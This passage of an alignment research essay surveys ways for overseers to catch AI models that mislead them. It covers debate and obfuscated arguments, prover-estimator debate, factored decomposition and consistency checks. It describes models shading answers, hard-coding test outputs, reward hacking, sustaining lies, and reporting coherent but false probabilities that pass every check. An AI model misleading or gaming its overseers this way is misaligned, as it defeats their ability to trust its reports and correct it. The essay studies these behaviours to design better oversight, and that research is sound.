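Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An overseer who followed Ought's rule and looked only at the weakest step would see 99%.

An obfuscated argument can be even worse. If exactly one of its 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, each step is again 99% likely to be true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero. Each step has the same probability in both arguments, so an overseer needs to know how the errors are related to tell the arguments apart. An overseer checking steps at random would have to check 50 to have an even chance of finding the false one.

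Splitting also reduces the penalty for this lie. Under the Brier score from the first section, claiming certainty about a step that is 99% likely to be true raises the expected penalty by 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Over 100 steps that comes to 0.01. Claiming certainty about the false answer would raise it by 1, a hundred times as much. The reporter can sincerely think each step is very probably true and shade its answer only by leaving out what it knows about the steps as a group.

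An overseer can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of each argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim in them was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can always say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which is also all that an honest opponent can say about an obfuscated argument.

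Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists the problem as unsolved.

### Putting questions to a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for another kind of evasion, in which a debater says something ambiguous early on and later picks whichever meaning is convenient. In their remedy, called cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

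Suppose a coding model reports that it "tested" all its functions. When the dispute turns to a function it never ran, the model replies that it counted reading the code as testing. The opponent then asks the saved copy what "tested" meant. If the copy answers that it ran every function, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. If it answers that reading the code was enough, the model is held to that weaker claim from the start, and the opponent can attack it.

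Unlike a model answering in a separate context, the saved copy has access to the original question and the answer it is defending. It lacks only the later part of the debate, so it can't fit its answer to the current dispute. People can't be copied, so the human experiments used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, so that an argument looks valid but isn't. Without cross-examination, judges who see only the final claims could miss the shift in meaning.

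Cross-examination doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the debater's answers needn't contradict each other. Every copy of the debater can say that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, and the opponent still can't show which of the two claims is false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a different use of copies, to test whether the debater could know what it claims to know. The opponent chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether the product has a factor in a given range. Because the opponent knows the answer, it can catch a copy that falsely claims to know it. But if the copy can tell the planted number from the one in the actual debate, it can admit ignorance about the planted number only. For some problems, making up a question with a known answer is also too hard.

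### Prover-estimator debate

Instead of asking the opponent to find the flaw, an overseer can ask how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed this in 2025 under the name prover-estimator debate. The current version is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, gives the answer and chooses how to split it. A second AI, the estimator, only states probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

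1. The prover states whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A computer draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. The outcome is 1 if it would be and 0 if not.
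5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict is the outcome.

In each round the prover receives

stake × direction × (outcome − the estimator's probability)

where the direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small payment at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

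Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent with giving the original claim no chance, so the estimator loses nothing in that round. The prover then has to pick a subclaim for the judge. If it calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Calling 90% too high also averages to zero. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have had to pick the false subclaim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

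If the prover knows that all ten subclaims are true, it gains 0.1 every time it says "too low". The prover therefore benefits from knowing more than the estimator, but not from an obfuscated argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, which use a number ρ (rho) for how fragile an argument is and *d* for the depth of the debate:

- An honest prover receives at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and no split is more fragile than ρ.
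- For any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average payment to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more.

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover receives at least 1/256. A prover that answers 10% of questions wrongly can be limited to about 0.9/256, so it does better by being honest. The difference is small and appears only as an average over many questions.

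The second result shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will produce it. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The upper bound on the estimator's size also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, with one factor growing from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten.

### Arguments that are too fragile

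The number ρ measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. This definition corrects an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem.

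Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument needs all 100 of its steps, and exactly one is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 100.

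The protocol therefore treats true but fragile arguments like false ones, and reliably rewards neither. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, and say that people should distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. A prover can still win if it finds a sturdier argument for the same answer. A coding model, for example, could supply many overlapping tests, so that its argument holds even if a few are weak. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check, which don't need a judge's opinion.

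In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes objected that its result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions repeatedly. She pointed out that an overseer could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the original problem was to distinguish those arguments from honest ones. The new protocol doesn't distinguish them for the examples from 2020. The stability condition also excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step.

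Jacob Pfau replied that this depends on what people believed before. He said that anyone who thought obfuscation would let false answers win should change their mind a lot, because the proof shows that false answers don't have to win. Barnes answered that she had always thought the danger was that honest arguments would lose. Irving agreed with her that the practical question is still open, and according to the post, nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments.

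Barnes is right about how much the result leaves unsolved, but the result is still useful to an overseer who mainly fears false reassurance. A model that claims its code is safe gains little from an argument with a hidden flaw. But the overseer may also have to reject a correct claim because the model has only a fragile argument for it.

### Letting the opponent reject the split

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second can then either choose a subclaim to dispute next or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the first debater loses.

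They illustrate this with the claim that most papers in a field support some assumption. If the first debater says that two thirds of the papers support it when most don't, the debater must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supporting. The opponent can pick one of those papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, without knowing where the errors are. If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets the opponent reject this second argument.

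Each level of splitting lowers the chance of exposing a lie. With three levels like the two-thirds example, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it. About 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability, whereas splitting each claim into 99 subclaims at all three levels leaves 970,299 final claims to check. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does, while the earlier protocol's guarantee against lies holds only on average.

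Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which means it can ask for verdicts but can't use knowledge of how people reach them. This supports Barnes's objection. When an argument needs every step, the opponent must search more or less everything, and better debate rules won't change that without some further assumption.

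An overseer can use the same idea without running a debate, by asking how many steps would have to be wrong for the answer to change. If one wrong step would be enough, the overseer can ask the reporter for a different argument. The reporter still chooses the steps, but it can no longer rely on a long argument that fails if any single step is wrong.

### When the reporter knows where the flaw is

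The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that the estimator can work out roughly what the prover can. A much stronger prover could build arguments that the estimator can't defend against. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the prover and estimator should be the same model or similar models, and that the estimator may need to see the prover's reasoning or the material it worked from.

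In the earlier example, a prover that can identify which of the ten subclaims is false can choose that one, say that 90% is too high and collect 0.9. It earns this reward despite giving a false answer, because it has information that the estimator lacks.

This matters for self-assessment, because a model often has information about its own work that nobody else has. If it skipped a test, it may know which one, whereas a second copy that sees only the final report would have to guess. Giving the second copy a complete record of the work would narrow the gap. The random checks in Li and colleagues' protocol don't require the opponent to know where the flaw is, but the judge must be able to recognise the false claim on reaching it, which a judge with no record of the tests couldn't do.

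### Training language models to debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles in prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged the debates. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to improve its Brier score and rewarded the prover mainly for exposing the estimator's errors and for arguments that led to correct answers.

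Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

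Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that model size doesn't fully explain it. But they also list the small models and shallow debates as limitations. These models couldn't split a claim sensibly, so we can learn little from the experiment about models that can. They also didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

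Google DeepMind had more success with a form of debate that doesn't split the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes training one model to solve mathematics problems while another criticised its solutions and a third judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and the solver's true accuracy rose and then fell. Adding the critic made accuracy level off above that earlier peak, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

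The critic misled the judge too. It wrote in capital letters, called flaws catastrophic and insisted that the judge reject the solution. The researchers had to limit the length of its criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. An opponent rewarded for finding faults therefore has its own reason to shade, by making the solution look worse than it is.

These results show that a critic can act as a check on a whole answer, but they don't show whether the check still works when the solver chooses how to split its argument. Pfau suggested one way to study this. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. The right answer is known, but a dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question.

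An overseer could measure more directly how much models gain from choosing the steps themselves. One group of models would defend false answers using steps they chose, and another group would defend the same answers using steps the overseer wrote. If judges caught fewer of the false answers in the first group, the difference would measure that gain.

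## Language models that answer each part without seeing the whole

A debater can choose convenient steps because it knows which answer it is defending. An overseer can remove that knowledge by sending each step to a fresh copy of the model that sees nothing else. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues introduced this approach in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) as a way to get written reasoning that reflects how a language model reached its answer.

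### Three ways to reason about one question

One of their sample questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three methods:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step in its own words, then answers.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them itself. It does all this in one context, so it sees the original question throughout.
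- Factored decomposition: the model writes the subquestions, and a fresh copy answers each one without seeing the original question. The model then receives the original question again, along with the subanswers (1996 and 2004), and chooses the final answer.

The model, which shared its base with Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions with each method. Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning directly, so the researchers altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there. Separately, they tried two misleading cues: a user who suggested a wrong answer, and a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A.

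| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
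| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The model got 79.7% right with worked examples but no written reasoning. Factored decomposition improved on that by only about a third as much as chain of thought did.

The user's suggestion did more damage when the model split the question and answered the parts in one context than when it didn't split the question at all. It did much less damage when fresh copies of the model answered the parts. The protection therefore seems to come from hiding the suggestion rather than from splitting the question. Some damage remained, probably because the model still saw the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that, when choosing the final answer, the model can ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias.

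None of these experiments measured shading. The cues nudged the model towards wrong answers, but the model had no goal of misleading anyone. A reporter's reasoning can also be faithful but false. If it lies in every subanswer and its final answer follows from those lies, shortening or altering the reasoning will change the answer, so the reporter will score well on both tests.

Later findings on faithfulness are mixed. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained to reason before answering are generally more faithful than others but still not reliably faithful, and studies using different methods and models can contradict each other.

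*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) strengthens the case for hiding information. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to make 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding the person's race and gender moved the model's answer by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into 98%. Asking the model to answer as if it didn't know these facts widened the average gap from its blind answers, the ones it gave when it really didn't know, to 9.24. Showing it a redacted version in the same conversation and telling it to consider only that version also widened the gap, to 7.25. The model came closest to its blind answers when it received the verdict of a fresh copy that had never seen the facts. An overseer therefore can't replace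 separate contexts with an instruction to disregard the original question.

### Why not knowing the purpose could limit shading

A copy that doesn't know what its answer is for can't tell whether to shade it up or down. The penalty model from the first section shows how ignorant the copy has to be. Suppose the copy thinks a low answer would help it with probability *q*, and a high answer would help it equally with probability 1 − *q*. Each unit of understatement then brings an expected gain of (2*q* − 1) × *g* instead of *g*. The table uses the first section's example of four parts, with *g* = 2 and a check of strictness 0.1 on each part.

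| How sure each copy is that a low answer helps | Shading in each answer | Shading in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 6 | 24 |
| 100% | 10 | 40 |

The undivided question led to shading of 10, so splitting it into four helps only if the copies are less than 62.5% sure. For *n* equal parts the limit is ½ + 1/(2*n*), which is 55% for ten parts. The overseer therefore has to hide the parts' purpose better as the number of parts grows.

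Models with a secret can reveal it when answering a question that seems unrelated. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained some models to act as if the user were a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of these models said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly, but used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. The leak is partly due to the researchers deliberately training the model to use the secret as well as deny it, a design that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had used earlier in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. A model trained only to conceal the secret might translate more carefully.

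An overseer who wants to know how often a coding model hard-codes expected outputs could similarly ask indirectly, by showing a fresh copy of the model one function and asking what it returns for an input that the tests don't cover. If the function works only for the tested inputs, an accurate answer reveals the hard-coding, and the copy has no obvious reason to answer inaccurately.

### How the purpose, or the motive, gets through

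The wording of a part can reveal its purpose. Christian and Mazor had GPT-4.1 write redacted questions for a fresh copy of itself. The questions never stated the person's race or gender, but they kept gendered pronouns 33% of the time when the model was told to ignore those facts and 18% of the time when it was told to estimate its answer without them. These leaks appear accidental, but a strategic model could leave such clues deliberately to inform its copies, which is a reason for the overseer to write the subquestions.

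A fresh context also removes only a motive that came from the old context. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied when pressured to. A copy that never receives the prompt that applies the pressure doesn't have that reason to lie. The organisers of a lie-detection contest in July 2026 relied on this, according to the research group EleutherAI, which took part. To find out what a model believed, they asked it the same question several times without pressure to lie and looked for a consistent answer.

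Training, by contrast, affects every copy. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 1,500 questions and answers about five subjects, with misleading answers for only one subject, and repeated this with each subject in turn. On new questions that the original model could answer correctly, the trained models gave wrong answers an average of 65% of the time in the subject with misleading training answers, compared with 3% in the other subjects. The test questions didn't mention any purpose, so the subject alone triggered the false answers. If an overseer split a geography question into smaller geography questions, each fresh copy of a model trained to mislead about geography would probably mislead on its part.

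Whoever combines the answers sees all of them, and usually the original question too. In a second experiment, Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 60 disputes between the user and someone else, along with the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. They conclude that the model sometimes sided with the user knowingly, since it overrode an unbiased verdict it had been given. The gap is small, and it wasn't statistically significant when they told the model not to be sycophantic.

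*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a stricter prompt for this stage, with instructions to treat every subanswer as correct and not to reason about the question afresh. But the model still sees the question, and GPT-4.1 was poor at ignoring what it had seen. Where possible, it is safer to have a computer program do the last step, such as comparing 1996 with 2004 to find which band is older, because the program has no preference between the answers.

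### Models that someone told or trained to mislead

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested splitting a question among fresh copies of a model that was misleading on purpose. The closest experiments use follow-up questions within a single conversation.

Vaugrante and colleagues told several models to deceive the user consistently, then asked a trivia, translation or mathematics question. If the answer was deceptive, they gave the model an unrelated task before asking a follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up rephrased the original question. For translation and mathematics, it built on the false answer. OpenAI's o1 gave a second deceptive answer 91% of the time, and about three quarters of these matched the first lie. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B complied at first in a large majority of cases, but deceived again only 7–8% of the time. The researchers suggest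 that keeping up a lie requires multi-step reasoning that some models can't do reliably. If so, newer models are probably better at it.

These models could look back at both the instruction and their first lie. If copies of a model answered in separate contexts, an overseer would have to decide whether to give each copy the instruction. The copies would have no reason to lie without it, but if they had it, they would have to invent lies that fit together without seeing one another's, which is a harder test than any of these models faced.

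The experiment also has a problem common to studies that order a model to lie. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, the model may only be playing the part of a deceiver, with no intention of fooling anyone. Training a model to deceive doesn't necessarily solve this, because it may come to believe the false statement or learn to repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. Three lie detectors that used the models' internal activity or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81–85% on models told to lie, but only 50–65% on these 13, where guessing would score 50%. A questioning method that works on models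 told to lie could also be much less accurate on models trained to deceive.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) has the widest range of follow-up questions, with thirteen kinds used after both honest and deceptive exchanges. Some make the model commit to specifics or to what its answer implies. Here too, the questions continue the original conversation.

Results conflict on whether a model will expose its own lie when asked to judge its answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found this simple method hard to beat on models trained to censor certain topics. In the July 2026 contest, a similar method did no better than chance, with a 0.51 probability of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

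EleutherAI scored 0.93 in that contest by splitting up the work of the judge, a smaller model, compared with 0.76 for the organisers' own judge. EleutherAI's judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, and separately turned the reply into a list of factual claims. It then decided whether the reply was deceptive. EleutherAI changed several things at once, so the split may not account for all of the gain. The method also relies on the judge having the facts, which it often wouldn't if the question were about the suspect's own past work.

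### Checking the answers against one another

Separate copies can't see one another's answers, but the overseer can see them all and look for contradictions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this with AI forecasters, asking each question separately. A model might give the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election and, in another context, give the Republicans 60% too. If nobody else can win, both forecasts can't be right. If the model had to trade at its own prices, someone could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out $1 whoever won.

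Their measure of inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee in this way, in a market whose prices move as the trader trades. If the model gives an event a probability *a* and its opposite a probability *b*, the measure is

−2 × ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

For 60% and 60%, the two square roots add to about 0.98, and the result is 0.04. The trader earns this by pushing both prices down to 50%, which gains about 22 cents on the party that loses and costs about 18 cents on the party that wins. Paleka and colleagues count a result of 0.01 or more as a failure, and 50% and 60% would produce roughly 0.01.

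Honest forecasters often fail this check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed it on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was strongest for a check of conditional probabilities, where it reached 0.92. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. The researchers point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

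A model that shades its answers can pass all of these checks. For example, when an overseer asks separate copies about a programming task, every copy can answer from the same false assumption that hard tasks are rarer and failures less likely than the model believes.

| Question | What the model believes | What the copies report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task hard? | 50% | 30% |
| Will the code fail if the task is hard? | 80% | 50% |
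| Will the code fail if the task is easy? | 20% | 10% |
| Is the task hard, and will the code fail? | 40% | 15% |
| Is the task hard, or will the code fail, or both? | 60% | 37% |
| Will the code fail? | 50% | 22% |
| Will the code work? | 50% | 78% |

The chances of failing and working add up to 100%. The chance of a hard task times the chance of failing on one is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Weighting the two failure rates by how common each kind of task is gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. Both results match the reported figures. The rule for "and" and "or" also holds, since 30% plus 22% equals 37% plus 15%. These answers therefore score zero on every check, as the honest answers would.

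This holds for any coherent picture, even a false one. If the picture were true, its probabilities would be fair prices, and no trader could expect to profit by trading at them. A profit guaranteed in every possible outcome would also be an expected profit, so no trader can be guaranteed one. Only evidence from outside the answers, such as a record of how often the code fails, can show that the picture is false.

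Cruder shading is easier to catch. If each copy takes 10 percentage points off any chance of failure, the answers still pass the first and third checks. But the copies now report a 50% chance that a task is hard, a 70% chance of failing a hard task, and a 30% chance of both, although multiplying the first two gives 35%. Separate contexts help because a copy can't adjust its answer to fit others it can't see. The overseer still can't treat the mismatch as proof of shading, because honest models often contradict themselves too.

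### When the whole and the parts disagree

An overseer can also compare the answer to the whole question with the answer that the parts produce. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this on nine models with 1,433 factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In one version, separate calls to the model answered in turn which countries were founders, what their capitals are, and which of those cities is furthest north. None of the calls, including the last, saw the original question, so none could overrule the answers to the parts to suit it. The researchers checked every split by hand, so a bad split couldn't explain a wrong answer.

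Splitting helped weaker models but did little for the strongest. Answering the parts in separate calls raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on all six sets of questions, in one case from 32% to 61%, but lowered GPT-5.1's on five of the six, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Splitting a question doesn't supply facts that a model lacks. When the strongest models gave different answers to the whole and to the parts, both answers were wrong in 67% of the cases the researchers summarised.

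Disagreement between the direct and split answers is still useful, because the overseer can use it to decide when the model should say "I don't know". A model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while its invented answers vary. Madhwal and colleagues rejected the direct answer whenever it conflicted with the split one, and compared this with asking the model whether it was sure. They scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of rejected answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that were rejected. On one difficult question set, the comparison using separate calls scored 0.64 for GPT-5.1, while asking the model whether it was sure scored 0.38.

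On another set the order reversed. The comparison scored 0.49 and the simple question 0.66, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer in both forms. Using both methods together raised the score to 0.74. But a model that is shading can also report that it is sure, and if its false answers to the whole question and to the parts agree, the comparison won't detect the shading.

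## Long-range forecasts split into a chain of short ones

Copies of a model can all agree on a false answer, and only outside evidence, such as a later outcome, will show that it is false. If the question is about the distant future, that evidence may come too late to influence a model that cares only about near-term rewards. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun proposes splitting such questions by date.

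The post imagines a model called Requiem that forecasts a US presidential election three months ahead. During training, its developers could check only its forecasts for the next month or so against real events. For longer forecasts, they rewarded answers that looked good at the time. Requiem therefore forecasts the next few weeks very well but gives polished, unreliable answers about the election, even though it could do better.

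### From August to November

Under the proposal, the overseer asks Requiem each month to predict its own next forecast, and scores that prediction when the forecast arrives. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Date | What the overseer asks | Chance that candidate A wins | What the overseer compares it with | Brier charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast in September about your October forecast? | 60% | The September answer, 64% | 0.0016 |
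| 7 September | What will you forecast in October? | 64% | The October answer, 70% | 0.0036 |
| 7 October | Who will win? | 70% | The result: A wins | 0.09 |

The overseer has a three-month forecast in August, and Requiem receives its score within a month. In the first section's penalty model, splitting helps only if it makes the checks strict enough. Here, splitting gives each short forecast in the chain a check that Requiem cares about, which the undivided question lacks.

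The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, a proper scoring rule makes it best for Requiem to state its true probability. In September, Requiem should therefore expect its October forecast to be honest and predict accordingly. Suppose it expects a debate to move A's chances to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. The average is 60%, which is also A's chance of winning in September, so 60% is the best answer both to what the October forecast will be and to how likely A is to win. The same reasoning applies in August. Arun adds that if Requiem could foresee a mistake in a later forecast, the later Requiem would have a reason to avoid it.

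A commenter on the forum post *Higher-order forecasts* suggests a similar chain for human forecasters, who may have little incentive to forecast 2050 well because the result is so far off.

### When the next forecast is a poor stand-in for the truth

The backwards argument relies on the probability rule that a rational forecaster's expectation of its own later estimate equals its present estimate. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that this rule generally fails for the average estimate of forecasters who have different private information. Suppose a public poll gives a candidate 50% of the vote, while the forecasters' private evidence averages 54%, the true figure. If both sources are equally reliable, the average estimate is 52%, the average prediction of that estimate is 51%, and the average prediction of that prediction is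 50.5%. Each further prediction halves the influence of the private evidence, because each forecaster knows that the others have seen the poll but not that forecaster's own evidence. This could happen to Requiem if each month's copy ran its own searches and couldn't see what earlier copies had found.

Passing on the earlier copies' work creates a different problem. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) studies payments based on another forecaster's report. If that other forecaster will read your report, you may gain by misleading them. In August, for example, Requiem could write a persuasive case for 60% to pull the September answer towards it. The paper proposes scoring people against a much later forecaster who has enough independent information to stand in for the truth. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium if the forecasters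 start from the same beliefs and several other conditions hold. The next forecast has some of this independence after a month of election news, but much less after a day.

The rule can also fail for a single model. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' beliefs at the start and end of their reasoning. In event forecasting and two other areas, the starting belief helped predict the change, because models tended to become more confident in what they already believed. If Requiem believes 70% today but expects its own reasoning to move it to 74% by next month whatever the news, the chain rewards it for answering 74% now.

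### The last score, the outcome and the promise

Without a final score based on the truth, Requiem could answer 50% every month and never lose a point. Even with such a score, the measurement it relies on may be wrong. If an overseer asks how many shortcuts a coding model has taken and scores the last forecast by the number that reviewers find, the model does best by forecasting that number rather than the number it took. Arun also worries that AI systems could take control of the rewards. A model asked whether AIs will take over might give the answer it expects those AIs to reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will be settled well before developers could lose control.

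Laboratory markets suggest that people may not reason backwards even when the final payment is real. In *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, share prices converged on their fundamental value when investors held the shares to the end and collected the dividends. When investors left early and received the market price, prices were no longer tied to fundamental value, and investors tended to reason forwards rather than backwards from the end. *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that when only speculators were trading, mispricing increased with the number of times the shares still had to change hands. Copies of one model, however, may predict each other better than strangers in a market can, and Arun would explain the backwards argument to the model.

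The forecast must also not affect the outcome. Arun gives the example of several AI companies asking whether their competitors will keep deploying models cautiously. The model forecasts a race, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true. *Asset price volatility and investment horizons* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2021) reports an experiment in which people forecast prices in a laboratory market. Those with short investment horizons coordinated on self-fulfilling predictions that extended past trends. Arun expects the problem to get worse if the model also acts in the world between forecasts, or if developers train other models to produce favourable forecasts.

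Finally, Requiem must believe that the overseer will score it as promised. If it thinks the exercise is a test, it has no reason to stop writing impressive answers. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AIs, and suggests that scoring only some of the forecasts might work almost as well.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose Requiem also gains a little from stating a high probability, and every copy knows this. Let *m* be the next forecast that it expects, or the true probability at the last link. Under the Brier score, it chooses the forecast *p* that maximises

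−(*p* − *m*)² + *bp*

where *b* is the strength of the bias. Raising *p* slightly gains *b* and costs 2(*p* − *m*) per unit, so Requiem stops at *p* = *m* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.02, each forecast is one percentage point above the next one it expects. Over five links this adds 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a single forecast that the overseer scores directly against the outcome.

Under the log score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, Requiem maximises

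*m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*) + *bp*

The best answer satisfies *p* − *m* = *bp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so *p* is about *m*/(1 − *b*). Each link therefore multiplies the forecast instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

| Links before the outcome | Brier score, *b* = 0.02, honest answer 30% | Log score, *b* = 0.2, honest answer 2% | Brier score, *b* = 0.2, honest answer 2% |
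|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 33% | 3.8% | 32% |
| 4 | 34% | 4.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 35% | 5.8% | 52% |

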